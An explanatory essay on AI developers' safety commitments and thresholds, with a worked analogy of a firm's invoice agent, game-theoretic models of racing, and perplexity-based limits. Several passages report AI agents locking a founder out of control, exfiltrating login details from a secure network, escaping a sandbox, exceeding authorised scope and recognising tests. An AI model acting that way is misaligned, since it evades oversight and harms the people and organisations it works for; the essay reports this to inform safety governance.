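Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading developers followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Under such a policy, a developer names a capability that would make grave harm much easier, chooses tests that would reveal it, and states who judges the results. The developer also states which safeguards a model with that capability needs and promises to hold the model back until they are in place. A firm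 that uses agents can write its rules in the same form.

| Part of the commitment | OpenAI and ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | The firm and its invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | Three or more wrong payments in a month |
| Test | Biology benchmarks and experts' judgement | A monthly check of payments against orders |
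| Safeguard | Closer scrutiny of every prompt about biology | A clerk approves every payment |
| Who decides | OpenAI | The head of finance or a named deputy |
| If the safeguard is missing | OpenAI holds back the release | The firm suspends the agent and pays by hand |

Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that ChatGPT Agent got four out of ten questions right on a hard biology benchmark, compared with 1.5 for an earlier model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached its biorisk threshold, but it switched on the safeguards anyway and then released the product. This was sensible because unnecessary safeguards would do little harm compared with what might happen if necessary ones were missing.

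Suppose the firm's agent normally makes an average of one wrong payment a month, and its mistakes are independent. A trigger of one wrong payment in a month would be met in about 63% of normal months, and staff would soon start making exceptions. A trigger of three would be met in 8% of them, or about once a year. If the agent got worse and averaged five wrong payments a month, the firm would still have an 88% chance of catching the change in the first month with a trigger of three.

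Some events should suspend an agent the first time they happen. According to an account that thezvi relays, in November 2026 an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra froze the lead agent in a company's group of agents and locked a founder out of his main way of controlling them. This began after the founder asked about an old security flaw and content filters stopped the lead agent. The invoice firm could have its login system suspend any agent that tries to change a person's access.

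Such a condition works only if a person or program notices the event. According to thezvi, an Accenture employee's personal Claude agent ran undetected on a secure US Defense Department network for two months and sent login details and a map of the network to a high-risk site.

The firm should also write down the conditions for ending a suspension. For example, the head of finance may restart the agent once somebody has found the cause and the agent has processed copies of the same invoices correctly. Without written conditions, the firm will probably restart the agent when the clerks get tired of doing its work.

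### Promises that changed before they applied

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. In 2023 the company promised to define level 4, including the warning signs to test for, by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without those warning-sign tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Companies should revise their policies as they learn, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite before it applies.

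Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic refuses to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. In June Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead.

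Anthropic no longer promises to pause when rivals are close and everyone is in a hurry. There is a reasonable case for this, because a company that pauses alone may only hand its lead to somebody less careful. But safeguards are also most likely to fall short under those conditions.

A promise can also fail because nobody checks that the safeguard is running. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used filters to stop its most capable models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, the filters did not run on 133 million chats by its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The invoice firm could guard against this by attempting a forbidden payment each month and confirming that the accounting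 system blocks it.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI slowed work on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in August 2026 because of its own rules. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

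On 1 September OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full hacking ability to a small group of testers.

The threshold changed what OpenAI did, and restricting the dangerous ability was a more precise response than withdrawing the whole model. But OpenAI set the threshold, assessed the model and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. The threshold also covered only hacking, whereas the testers who could not determine whether Astra was safe were worried that it recognised so many of their tests.

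Later in September an agent escaped from a sandbox (a closed training environment), and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, as Constantin recounts in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By 26 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

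In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cite the September pause and say it came at "a real competitive cost". They don't say when work resumed or which safeguards justified resuming it, so outsiders can't tell from the essay whether OpenAI met its own condition for starting again.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is better evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a planned product over the model's tendency to stray outside its scope. That fault matters to both concerns, since it can lead an agent to damage a customer's records today and could help a more capable system escape control. Customers choosing GPT-6.2 have good reason to ask how it did on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

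OpenAI has also tried to set conditions that apply before release. On 14 September Altman argued that frameworks like Anthropic's and OpenAI's had focused on the release of finished models, and that companies now needed rules for development. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that a step is safe enough, before each reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. This addresses a gap in release rules, which don't cover a company's internal use of its models. The safeguard would be stronger if someone outside OpenAI could reject the safety case.

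### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Some policies include an early-warning threshold, which a developer sets below the dangerous level to leave time to prepare. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, as Newman, Raman and colleagues note in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025). Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and whether the company has crossed it is disputed.

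In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to rud.is, Anthropic seemed less sure of this than before because its best tests had saturated. Models now score so well on them that the results no longer distinguish a safe level of ability from a dangerous one.

METR reviewed that report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models Anthropic had in July may plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The warning is useful only if the developer then prepares.

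According to thezvi, Anthropic was telling prospective investors by early November that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's assessment and the policy, and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have met that definition already, thezvi also reports. McCandlish's promised analysis will cover where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

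Whether Anthropic has crossed a twofold threshold may depend on how the threshold is worded. On METR's central figures, Anthropic is moving at twice its earlier pace, and without AI it would be moving at 1.2 times its earlier pace, so AI multiplies its pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic would then have crossed a threshold set at twice its earlier pace but not one set at twice its pace without AI. If its pace had actually tripled and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, the multiplier would be 3/1.4, or about 2.1, and Anthropic would have crossed both thresholds.

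A company that interprets its own threshold can choose the reading that lets it continue. Newman and colleagues argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee thresholds, because the public bears the risk. Outside review has already had some effect. After METR criticised the automated research section of the February risk report, Anthropic planned to change it, and METR published an updated review that anticipated the changes.

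### Why rivals find it hard to wait

A developer may keep its promise while a rival breaks the same one. Suppose two developers must each choose whether to wait for better safeguards or rush ahead. The table shows one developer's gains, in invented units.

| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer waits | 3 | 1 |
| The developer rushes | 4 | 2 |

If the rival waits, a developer gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If the rival rushes, the developer gets 2 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Each developer therefore does better by rushing whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had waited.

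Now suppose somebody detects rushing with probability *p*, and a developer that is caught loses 2. Rushing is then worth 4 − 2*p* against a rival that waits and 2 − 2*p* against one that rushes. Waiting is better in the first case if 3 > 4 − 2*p* and in the second if 1 > 2 − 2*p*. Both conditions simplify to *p* > ½. A heavier penalty makes up for weaker detection. If a developer that is caught loses 10, *p* has to exceed only one tenth.

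By the same calculation, an agreement with a penalty of 2 would break down if a developer could gain a decisive advantage worth 20 by rushing alone, because even certain detection would leave it with 18. Developers therefore have to make such agreements work before anyone thinks superintelligence is within reach.

Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. If both developers feel that way, rushing alone should look less attractive. If its value drops from 4 to 2.5, a developer that trusts its rival to wait will wait too, even with no penalty for rushing. But a developer that expects its rival to rush will still rush, and with these numbers it will wait only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will.

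That degree of trust is scarce. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα* describes deep distrust between Altman and Amodei while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and OpenAI needed money for computing power. Altman and Brockman also complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

Amodei thinks reputation already changes the payoffs. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that those companies soon take more interest in that practice. In the first table, if a reputation for waiting were worth more than 1, waiting would be the better choice even without detection. Zvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence so that it can exert this influence, and that its racing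 leads others to race.

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is one of the forerunners of OpenAI's proposal. Constantin counts 1,134 signatories from the staff of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter provides no way to penalise anyone, but its signatories would be among the first to know if their employer broke an agreement. If 20 of them knew about a breach and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which is high enough to make waiting the better choice in the original example. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 33%, which is too low. Balesni's account of frightened former colleagues at OpenAI is therefore a concern for agreements between laboratories as well as for evaluators.

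### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In the essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose two principles for the industry. The first is that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and raise the limit as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people could not understand it.

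Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that developers promise not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. He thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up.

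Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

If a model gave the four tokens that actually appeared probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had given each one a probability of 1/4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

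The measure saturates more slowly than a set of exam questions. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's published scores as roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. Standard perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these figures must use a different scale.

Perplexity is harder to compare between laboratories. Suppose one company's model treats "reconciliation" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another's splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both give the word the same probability, but their perplexities on it are 16 and 4. Developers could correct for this by scoring each character instead of each token, but they would also have to agree on which text to use.

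Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki accepts that the scores are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while training its agents to be more persistent or better at using tools. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity is a poor guide to how far a model exceeds people, because people don't normally spend their time guessing the next token. It could be useful as one measurement among several, as OpenAI intends, but it would be a weak limit on its own.

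The condition attached to the first limit is more promising. Altman and Brockman want it to concern monitorability, meaning whether people can still tell what a model is doing. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman has explained that reading a model's written reasoning may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it out. A milestone could require monitors to catch a set share of deliberately planted misbehaviour. This requirement would also benefit a firm whose invoice agent edits its accounts.

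Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their proposal therefore sets neither the chance of detection nor the penalty in the two-developer example. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further on enforcement. It suggested an agreed limit on each year's growth in capability, backed by an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits.

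### Anthropic's answer and its critics

Amodei welcomed the publication of perplexity scores as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI, but he wants the law to enforce limits. Under his proposal, authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that lacked the safeguards its capabilities required. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research.

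Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if security is still inadequate then, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The February policy did not require this delay while rivals carried on, so in this case Anthropic has been more cautious than its written commitment.

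Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled how much time such measures would buy. These are the median results from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One six-week postponement of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
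| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Still, a six-week postponement may delay progress by much less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues. A waiting period has more effect because it applies again with each new model.

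Lifland supports longer waits, but he would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. He thinks risk assessment is too immature to determine which models to block without contested judgements. A cap would require fewer such judgements, although it could hold back safe research along with dangerous research. He also doubts that the United States can make the risk very small without an agreement with China, because he expects reducing the risk that far to take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter.

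*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay took place. It notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October share prospectus. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but the company still controls both dates and decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day wait allows, and what counts as capabilities research, which it forbids.

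The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could remove much of this doubt by confirming when pretraining starts and examining what the company does with each new model during its first 14 days. For that to be a real test, Anthropic would have to publish, before January, its conditions for starting, including what it will do if the work falls short while a rival is about to release a better model.
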